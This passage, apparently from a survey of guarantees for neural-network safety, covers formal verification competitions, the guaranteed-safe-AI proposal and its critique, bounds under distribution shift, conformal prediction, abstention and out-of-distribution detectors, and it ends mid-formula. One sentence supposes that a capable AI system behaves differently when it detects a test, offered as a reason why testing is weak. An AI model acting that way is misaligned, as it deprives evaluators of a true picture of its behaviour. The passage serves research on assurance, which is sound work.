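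One VNN-COMP benchmark has 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. In 2025, three tools solved them all, while PyRAT solved 59 and nnenum 44. NP-completeness therefore doesn't make verification hopeless in practice, but engineers can't be sure beforehand that a given network will be easy to verify.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers, including the Lipschitz certifier that Murray tested, assume exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently.

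If small discrepancies are forgiven, a proof and a counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct. The output of the two-neuron network never exceeds 1, so a verifier could correctly prove that it never exceeds 1.00005. But if the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell short of the bound by up to 0.0001, they would also have to accept x = 1, where the output is exactly 1.

When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in 2025, the number of answers ruled incorrect rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, but stayed at zero for α,β-CROWN. In 2026, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle the borderline cases, since the fixed environment also rounds numbers.

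Rounding error is probably the easiest limitation to manage. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also verify a stricter property than they need, such as a limit of 1.19 instead of 1.2, if they know that rounding errors are smaller than the difference.

### Writing down the property

Nobody can write down which arrangements of 150,528 brightness values show a pedestrian. Image benchmarks therefore mostly start from a photograph whose label is known and instead require the network to keep that label throughout a small region around it. Like a certified radius, a proof of this property shows that the network's output is stable across the region, but not that it is correct everywhere in it.

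The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what engineers want, but a network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in situations that none of them describes. They also concern single advisories, while avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the pilot and aircraft respond.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to convert each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The benchmark has two such networks, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that deals with medical questions. Its designers generated reworded versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of the 1,080 boxes. However, a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence, so these counterexamples may never occur in practice. A rewording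 that the designers did not generate may also fall outside the box. Any proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces its inputs.

### Writing down the region

A proof covers only the inputs in its region, and the region is often tiny. In one benchmark for an indoor robot, the camera moves only slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. For a region that small, verification tools can prove that the robot's classifier recognises an object from almost exactly the same position, but not that it will recognise the object from across the room.

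An input can also lie inside the verified region even though nobody foresaw the situation. The five ACAS Xu inputs describe a single intruder. If a second aircraft approached from the left, the numbers for the first could still be well inside the region. The proof would remain valid, but a left turn might cause a collision. The wet road in the shuttle example caused the same problem.

The guarantee from formal verification therefore depends on new inputs lying inside the stated region, rather than close to checked inputs, and on the input numbers including everything relevant to safety. The region can be much larger than the neighbourhood of a checked point, as it is for ACAS Xu, but the designers still have to foresee what belongs in it.

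### Letting a generative model define the region

Realistic changes, such as snow or a tilted camera, alter many pixels in a coordinated way. A box that allows every pixel to change independently would have to be enormous to include them, and most of the images in it would be meaningless. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) instead train a generative model to produce the changes. The model takes an image and a short list of numbers that control the type and strength of the change, and outputs the altered image. The verifier treats the generative model and the classifier as a single network and proves a property for every setting of the control numbers in a chosen range.

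A VNN-COMP benchmark applies this to images of handwritten digits that have been sheared (slanted). In 2025, three tools solved all 72 problems, with 65 proofs and seven counterexamples. Another benchmark replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative model. The model's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The region to verify therefore has only four dimensions, which helps with the exponential growth in computation described earlier. Six tools solved all 60 problems, which were to determine whether the controller stays close to a simpler approximation of it.

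These proofs cover realistic changes that a small box around an image would miss, but only those that the generative model can produce. If the model never learned to generate the glare of a low sun on a wet runway, no setting of its control numbers will produce it. Developers also need examples of a shift to train the model, so the method works only for shifts they already know about. The proofs assume that the generative model is accurate, which nobody has verified for all real images.

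### Proofs about a controller and its environment

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, tests proofs about a network controller together with equations for the system it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. Each tool starts with a region of possible initial states and bounds the commands the network could give there. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose all the states that could follow, and repeats this at every step. If the enclosure never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe from every starting point in the region.

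In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The following car starts about 80 to 100 metres behind at roughly 30 m/s, and its controller issues a new command every tenth of a second. The gap between the cars must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it stays that large for the next five seconds, and each took at most 3.2 seconds.

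Whether a system is safe can depend on its environment as well as its networks, as an aircraft benchmark shows. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and a set of small networks advises the pilot every second. For ten seconds, the pilot must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The networks are the same in both cases, so a proof about the networks alone could not show which case is safe.

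The enclosures contain some states the system can never reach, and these errors build up from step to step. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the simulated flights look stable, but one tool's enclosure grows until it is useless. No tool has solved that benchmark in full, although another tool proved the system safe when the initial speed in each direction was halved. The controllers are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

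Training a controller on whole sets of states can make it much faster to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify a normally trained one.

A related VNN-COMP benchmark tests learned safety certificates, which resemble the barrier functions described earlier. The verifier must determine whether a certificate's conditions hold everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and six invalid. For small networks, this improves on the covering argument.

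### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components for extending this approach to much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

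Formal verification is appealing partly because testing is weak. A capable system may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a proof covers every situation in the world model, including those nobody has listed individually. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so an AI system could write the proof without anyone having to trust the system.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that nobody can prove a model of the physical world is accurate. He also argues that the threats people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to create a pathogen, involve processes too complicated to model in the necessary detail. A proof about an inaccurate model could give false confidence.

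In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time, but a fourth, immrax, found that it does not. The results differ because immrax modelled the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the others modelled it as updating its command 20 times a second. Which result applies depends on the actual hardware.

Supporters of the proposal can accept Dickson's logical point, since Dalrymple and colleagues already define the guarantee relative to a world model. Engineers cannot prove that their models of bridges or aircraft are accurate either, yet calculations based on those models have made both much safer. To be cautious, engineers can also build a model that allows for a range of possibilities instead of making one exact prediction. For example, a model of the driverless shuttle could allow for braking anywhere between 2 and 6 m/s². A proof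 that holds for the whole range covers both dry and wet roads, even if nobody knows the exact grip.

This reply is convincing where engineers know the range of possibilities, but covering a wider range restricts what the system can do. At 6 m/s, the shuttle stops in 3 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², and in 9 metres at 2 m/s². If the model also has to cover ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 18 metres and the shuttle has to drive more slowly everywhere. For an AI system that advises millions of people, a model broad enough to include every relevant effect might rule out almost every useful action. Nobody has yet demonstrated a world model and a specification that avoid this problem for a general-purpose system.

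Another reply is to monitor the system in use and switch to a simple, verified fallback when observations contradict the world model. This would limit the harm from some modelling errors, provided the monitor detects them in time and the fallback is safe in the situation the model failed to predict.

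## Guarantees on average error when the data shift

Formal verification covers every input in a region, but someone must specify the region. Learning theorists have pursued a weaker guarantee, a limit on a system's average error when the input distribution changes. This doesn't require specifying a region, but the limit still depends on how the new data relate to the old, and nobody can fully check that relation without the right answers for the new data.

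### A bound with one hidden term

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on email from one group of users and then gives it to a new user, whose messages nobody has labelled. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that whatever rule the filter has learned,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ.

D and λ depend on the set of rules that training can choose from, such as all linear rules. Any two rules in the set disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those shares across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that a single rule in the set can achieve. If the filter misjudges 2% of the old messages, and D is 5% and λ is 3%, then it misjudges at most 10% of the new user's messages.

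The proof compares the filter with the best joint rule, whose error rates on old and new messages sum to λ. On new messages, the filter can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint rule or where the joint rule is also wrong. The two disagree at most D more often on new messages than on old ones, and on old messages they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The filter's error rate on new messages is therefore at most its error rate on old messages plus D plus λ.

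Developers can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse the classifier does, the smaller D is. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For linear rules with nine input variables and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is about 57 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. With a million inputs from each, the allowance falls to about 7 points.

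λ can't be estimated from unlabelled data, however much there is, because it depends on the correct labels for the new inputs. For example, if the new user is a pharmacist who wants the drug advertisements that everyone else calls spam, no single rule suits both the pharmacist and the other users, and you can't tell this from the text of the messages.

### Why no learning method can avoid it

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for λ. In a simple version of their construction, the inputs are hundredths. The old inputs are the odd ones, from 0.01 to 0.99, and the right answer for each is 0. The new inputs are the even ones, from 0.00 to 0.98. Each available rule answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, so any two rules disagree only between their thresholds. Any interval contains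 nearly the same share of the old inputs as of the new, so D is 2%.

λ is 0 if the right answer for every even hundredth is 0, and 98% if it is always 1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and its two error rates always add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one case. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input has one answer in the old data and a different answer in the new data.

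The general theorem covers every learning algorithm and any number of examples. Even when D is tiny, there are cases of covariate shift in which the error is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%. The same is true when λ is tiny but D is large. A small D and a small λ are sufficient together. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition and is redundant when both hold.

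Developers sometimes shrink D by training a network to convert old and new inputs into internal features with the same distribution. This can increase λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the old inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −0.5. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1.5. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect on both. Suppose the network adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so D is zero, but the old answers are 1 in the upper half and the new ones are 1 in the lower half. Every rule's two error rates now sum to 100%, so λ has risen from 0 to 100%, and the developers would have no sign of this from the fall in D.

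### Measuring how far the inputs moved

The hundredths example works because the right answers alternate as fast as possible. The second premise of the smoothness argument would exclude it by limiting how quickly the right answers can change.

The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let g(x) be the expected loss at input x, where the loss measures how bad the system's answer is, and let G be the Lipschitz constant of g. Moving an input from x to x′ raises its expected loss by at most G · d(x, x′). Averaging over all the moves gives

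average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + G · W.

G depends on how quickly both the system's output and the right answer can change. If the loss is |f(x) − y(x)|, where f(x) is the output and y(x) is the right answer, G is at most L + K, where L and K are the Lipschitz constants of f and y. The shuttle's proof used the same sum. When the right answer is random and either 0 or 1, and f stays between 0 and 1, K is the Lipschitz constant of the probability that the answer is 1.

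*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that omits K. Lemma 3.8 in the version of 6 February assumes covariate shift and limits the rise in loss to W times the Lipschitz constants of the system and the loss function. A simple case contradicts it. Suppose the system always outputs 0, so L is 0. The right answer is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and the loss is the absolute error. The old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives an average loss of 0.5. The new inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Moving each x to 0.5 + x/2 turns the old distribution into the new one, with an average move of 0.25. The lemma therefore limits the new loss to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, but the right answer is 1 for all the new inputs, so the loss is 1.

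The error is in the proof, which compares the losses at x and x′ but uses the right answers at x for both. Gokavarapu and colleagues do warn that their bound fails if the right answer for a given input changes between training and use, but that doesn't happen in this example. Adding K repairs the bound. If the right answer jumps suddenly, K is infinite and the repaired bound gives no guarantee. If instead the right answer is x, K is 1 and the bound is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, which equals the true loss. Unlike L, K depends on the task, not the network.

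### Shifts that carry their labels with them

K drops out if each input keeps its right answer as it moves, as a photograph of a chair does when someone darkens it. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use this to certify accuracy under changes such as a shift in colour balance. Their method resembles randomised smoothing, but the noise alters the colour settings instead of individual pixels, and the system needs only one noisy copy of each image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, accuracy falls by at most

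erf(W / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1, and W is now the average size of the colour change. A change of 1 doubles the strength of one colour. With σ = 1, an average change of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and an average change of 0.5 by at most 20. As in randomised smoothing, the network itself can be steep.

For CIFAR-10, one version of the method certifies 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size. It keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and discards the others. It also rescales each image's brightness, so strengthening or weakening the remaining channel makes no difference.

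To use such a certificate, developers must know what kind of change will occur, roughly how large it will be on average, and that it won't alter the correct answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measures may not suit more complicated shifts, and they leave weather patterns and facial expressions to future work. They also point out that the guarantee covers overall accuracy, not individual predictions. An average change of 0.1 could mean that every image changes by 0.1, or that one in a hundred changes by 10 while the rest stay the same, and the network misreads every changed image.

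### The same inputs in new proportions

When new data contain familiar kinds of input in different proportions, developers can give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies this weighting to prediction ranges. Ordinary conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out examples and puts a range around each new prediction, just wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those errors. If the new data come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the range contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

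Suppose a model predicts stopping distances from inputs that include road wetness, and the held-out examples are 800 dry roads and 200 wet ones. Every dry-road prediction is off by 1 m. On wet roads, 60% of predictions are off by 1 m, 30% by 3 m and 10% by 6 m. A range of ±1 m covers 92% of the held-out examples. But if 80% of roads are wet when the model is deployed, the same range covers only 68%. The weighted method counts each dry example as 0.25 and each wet one as 4, to match the new proportions, and widens the range to ±3 m, which covers 92% of cases in deployment.

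The remaining 8% are all wet roads on which the prediction is off by 6 m. The 90% guarantee averages over all roads, so the model can fail on one wet road in ten and still meet it. If an input is so rare in the old data that its own weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the method returns an unlimited range, which is valid but doesn't help a driver.

Reweighting requires that the correct answer for each input stay the same and that the old data include every kind of input in the new data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that weighted estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and that new data typically fall outside the range of the old data in the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning. The basic guarantee also assumes that the weights are known, so it doesn't cover the error introduced by estimating them from data.

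Weighting can even make a good model useless. In another example by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 0 between, say, 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The new inputs all lie above 0.9. The model must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7 and gets every new input wrong, while weighted training gets every one right. But if the right answers for the new inputs are all 0, weighted training gets every one wrong and ordinary training gets every one right. Interleaving old and new inputs, as in the hundredths example, causes the same failure without changing the right answer for any single input.

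Even under stronger assumptions, learning the new task can require a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a simple rule fits the new task perfectly and the two distributions are closely related. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect.

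A similar idea can update a safety estimate after deployment. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, record how strongly selected neurons respond in operation, then remove test examples until the rest produce similar responses. If a model errs on 1% of dry roads and 10% of wet ones, a test set that is 80% dry gives an error rate of 2.8%. Removing dry examples until half of the set is wet raises the estimate to 5.5%. The method needs no new labels or stored images, but it assumes that the chosen neurons reflect everything relevant about the inputs. Cheng and colleagues tested a prototype on handwritten digits using 20 neurons.

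### Permission to reject

A guarantee becomes possible under much larger shifts if the system may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues developed this approach in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their algorithm takes labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. It looks for rules that agree with the learned rule on the old examples but disagree with it on many of the new ones, and it declines to answer on the new inputs where such a rule and the learned rule disagree.

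For instance, suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correct output of 1 only above 0.3, and the new inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. If the true rule must be a single threshold, every rule that fits the old data outputs 1 for all inputs above 1, so the algorithm rejects nothing. If the true rule may be an interval, a rule that outputs 1 from 0.3 to 1 and a rule that outputs 1 from 0.3 to 2 both fit the old data. They disagree on inputs above 1, so the algorithm rejects those inputs, which are half of the new data.

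With enough examples, the system wrongly answers only a small share of the new inputs and would reject only a small share of inputs like those it was trained on. The new distribution can be anything, even one chosen by an adversary, but the true rule must belong to a known set of limited complexity and stay the same in use. Nothing limits how many new inputs the system rejects, so it may reject nearly everything on thoroughly novel data, which is safe only if there is a safe fallback.

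The algorithms in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) either reject the new data set as a whole or return a classifier with a guaranteed error rate on it. They must accept data from the same distribution as the training inputs. One kind of test compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the new inputs with those of the training distribution. If the data pass, any shift is harmless to the classifier, but the test may also reject data with a harmless shift. The efficient versions need strong assumptions, such as normally distributed training inputs and a linear rule. The tests use no labels from the new data, so they can't detect a change in the correct labels, and the guarantee weakens as λ grows.

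Unlike most detectors of unfamiliar inputs in practical use, both approaches judge novelty by whether it could change the answer. But they limit only the rate of accepted mistakes. If that limit is 1%, all the accepted mistakes could come from a single rare situation.

### Rules that use few features

Some shifts are very large by every measure so far but plainly harmless. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. In use, that pixel is yellow. Two rules can agree whenever the pixel is red and disagree whenever it is yellow, so D can take its largest possible value, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. There is also a real danger, because the training data fit the rule "give the correct answer if the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise",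 which gets every new photograph wrong.

Aaronson and colleagues exclude most such rules by considering only those that depend on at most k of the n input features. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule both qualify. If the features that either of them uses have the same joint distribution in the old and the new data, the learned rule is wrong equally often on both, because nothing else affects either rule's answer. All the other features can change arbitrarily. To make that error at most ε with high probability, the number of training examples has to grow roughly in proportion to

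(d + k · log n) / ε,

where d measures the complexity of rules on k features. Searching a million features instead of a thousand only doubles the term k · log n. A variant of the theorem covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features, which matters because a network's first layer usually mixes its inputs.

Developers can in principle find out which features the learned rule uses, but not which ones the true rule uses. For example, a speed controller trained only on dry roads may ignore wetness. The theorem covers its behaviour on wet roads only if the correct speed doesn't depend on wetness either. Ordinary training also doesn't ensure that a network relies on few features, so the theorem is more a description of when generalisation should succeed than a certificate for any particular network.

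Another version of the theorem lets the distributions of the relevant features differ. Every event with a probability of at least ε in the new data must have had at least r times that probability in the old data, and the number of examples required rises roughly in proportion to 1/r. Events rarer than ε are exempt. If ε is 0.1%, a child running into the road in one scene out of 2,000 may be entirely absent from the training data. When no available rule fits perfectly, the guaranteed error becomes

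(opt + λ) / r + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any available rule achieves on the old data. The hidden term λ has come back.

### From a low average to a worst case

A low average limits the worst case if the expected loss is smooth, but the limit is useful only when the inputs have few dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the inputs are spread evenly, the expected loss has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the maximum norm, and an expected loss of 1 represents a catastrophe. If the expected loss reaches 1 at some point, it is at least 0.5 everywhere within 0.1 of that point.

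If each input is a single number and the point is at least 0.1 from either end of the range, that neighbourhood contains 20% of the inputs. A catastrophe at the point would then make the average loss at least 10%, so a guarantee that the average is lower rules it out. The neighbourhood's share of the inputs shrinks exponentially as the inputs get longer, which is also why the covering argument requires so many checks. With ten numbers per input, the guaranteed average would have to be below one in 20 million to rule out the catastrophe.

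## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to act

The guarantees described so far can fail when a new input is too unlike the old ones, so many developers add an out-of-distribution detector. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain, which means asking for help or taking a fallback action instead of acting on the input. A reliable detector would let developers test the third premise of the smoothness argument, that every new input lies close to a checked one, instead of assuming it.

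### Scores, thresholds and errors

The simplest score is a classifier's top-class probability, with a low value treated as a sign of novelty. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 1,000 held-out photographs like those in training, and 50 of them get a top-class probability below 0.62. A detector with its threshold at 0.62 would wrongly flag those 50, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 400 out of 1,000 novel photographs score above 0.62, the detector accepts them as familiar, a miss rate of 40%. Raising the threshold would catch more novel photographs but cause more false alarms. Developers can set the false-alarm rate in advance by testing familiar inputs, but they can measure the miss rate only for kinds of novelty they have thought of.

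Energy is a score that adds up the evidence for all the classes. If the network's class scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the energy is

log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …),

and a low value suggests novelty. A photograph with class scores of 8, 2 and 2 and another with scores of 5, −1 and −1 both have a top-class probability of 99.5%, because that probability depends only on the differences between the scores. Their energies are about 8 and 5, so a threshold of 6 would flag only the second.

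Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features z with the average features μ of each class and takes the smallest result:

min (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If cats average 3 on that feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, a picture with a value of 5 is four standard deviations from the cat average. It scores 16, provided every other class average is further away.

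A detector can also use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the distribution of the training inputs and estimates a likelihood p(x) for each new input, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood.

### Near and far novelty

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on common image collections. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random novel input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. For a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, near novelty means other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, and far novelty means digits, textures and scenery. The table gives the AUROC of five scores, in per cent. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training examples in feature space, and ASH removes most of the signals in a late layer before computing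 a score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and no method in the full comparison is best on every benchmark. The gap between near and far novelty on ImageNet comes partly from how the two were defined. With 1,000 classes, it is hard to say which other objects are similar, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the novel datasets by how hard they were to detect.

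Newer detectors often use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and phrases similar representations. A developer only has to list the names of the familiar classes. The MCM detector compares the picture with each name, converts the similarities into probabilities, and uses the highest as its score. NegLabel adds thousands of unrelated words, exponentiates the similarities, and uses the class names' share of the total as its score. If the class names contribute 3 and the unrelated words 1, the picture scores 75%.

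Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that an unrelated word can match a familiar picture too well. A picture of a triceratops might match "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matches "triceratops". Their method, InterNeg, chooses words by comparing them with sample pictures instead of with the class names. In their own tests on ImageNet, it reaches an AUROC of 82.2% for near novelty and 96.7% for far novelty, compared with 75.2% and 94.9% for NegLabel. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.2% and 96.1% by combining ASH with a conventional network trained on distorted images. InterNeg doesn't need to train a classifier, but near novelty is still about as hard to detect as it was in 2023. An AUROC of 82% means that a familiar picture is rated as more novel than a truly novel one in almost one comparison out of five.

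A detector's results on ImageNet may also be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors with 17 sets of familiar images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Every detector then missed at least 89% of the novel images in its worst setting.

De la Jara and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how strongly a picture matches its best class name from how much that name stands out from the others. MCM uses only the second, like the top-class probability in the example with scores of 8 and 5. In a collection of 200 bird species, the strength of the match separates familiar from novel pictures almost perfectly. A detector that uses it missed 2% of the novel pictures, while MCM missed 23%. In satellite images and line drawings, no class name stands out even for familiar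 pictures, so MCM does little better than chance.

NegLabel's unrelated words also change little from one set of familiar images to another. Around 90% of the words it chose for ImageNet reappeared when the familiar images were small photographs or handwritten digits. Its miss rate was 13 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38 points higher on the digits. De la Jara and colleagues propose flagging a picture if any of several signals is unusually weak, which reduced MCM's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. This is a useful gain, but developers still have to test a detector in their own setting, with examples of the kinds of novel input they expect.

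### Why likelihood can mislead

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

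One reason is that the most likely input can be very unusual. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent values, each normally distributed around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. A completely grey image has the highest likelihood, about e^500 times that of a typical image. But almost all images drawn this way lie at a distance of about √1,000, or 32, from the grey one. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would accept the grey image.

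Even a perfectly estimated likelihood can also be the wrong quantity for detecting novel inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly rates inputs as more unfamiliar the further they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it rates larger inputs as more unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 92%. The best score is the likelihood under the novel distribution divided by the likelihood under the familiar one, which developers can't calculate without knowing the distribution of novel inputs.

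### When detection is learnable

Even an ideal learner cannot detect every kind of novelty from familiar examples alone. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved general theorems about this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and familiar inputs are A or B with equal probability. The aim is to minimise the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

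If every novel input is C, the best rule flags only C and has an error of 0. If every novel input is B, that rule misses all of them and has an error of 50%. Flagging B as well would reject half of the familiar inputs but miss no novel ones, which lowers the error to 25%. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the learner can't work out from them whether to flag B, however many it has.

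The overlap causes the trouble, since B can be either familiar or novel. If familiar and novel inputs never overlap and there are finitely many possible inputs, a learner that can use any rule succeeds by flagging everything it hasn't seen, because with enough examples it will have seen nearly all the familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues proved detection learnable in this case, among others, but for photographs it would take an impossible number of examples. A practical detector has to accept inputs that resemble the examples without matching them, so it needs a measure of distance that separates familiar inputs from novel ones.

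Zhang and colleagues' definition of novelty rules out almost all overlap, but it applies to pairs of inputs and labels. A detector receives only the input, so it can't flag a concept shift such as the shuttle's wet road, where only the right answer has changed.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that the most popular detectors would remain unreliable even with better formulas. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what distinguishes cats from dogs. Its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane happens to share a few features with dogs.

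Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. With networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on class probabilities could not distinguish striped textures from familiar images. The same scores often flagged familiar photographs as novel when they contained several objects, because more than one label was right. Across 14 networks, detectors of this kind, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted over 60% of novel ones on average.

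Developers can train a network to detect novel inputs by showing it examples, but Li and colleagues found that this works mainly for inputs similar to those examples. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", and it recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outside images improved detection in most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. Other methods use statistics to measure uncertainty about the network's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even for inputs that are nothing like the data.

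One good reply to part of this argument is that networks trained on very broad data have learned many features that their final task does not need. Li and colleagues accept that such training helps, but they still found an error of more than 5% for their largest model on a difficult dataset, even when a separate classifier had access to both familiar and novel examples. They call this error irreducible, though their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better.

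Another reply is that safety doesn't always require detecting novelty. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, abstaining may be sensible even though the photograph is familiar. A familiar object in an unusual style doesn't need to be flagged if the network still recognises it. If the aim is to catch answers that are likely to be wrong, some of the errors that Li and colleagues count are harmless or even useful. But confident answers about striped textures are still mistakes. A detector can reduce the number of such mistakes, but passing it doesn't show that an input is safe.

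### What a certified detector proves

Some detectors come with certificates. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two simple density models, one for familiar inputs and a broader one for everything else. Let p_in and p_out be the two densities at an input, and let K be the number of classes. If the two kinds of input are equally common beforehand, the combined system's confidence is at most

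(p_in + p_out / K) / (p_in + p_out).

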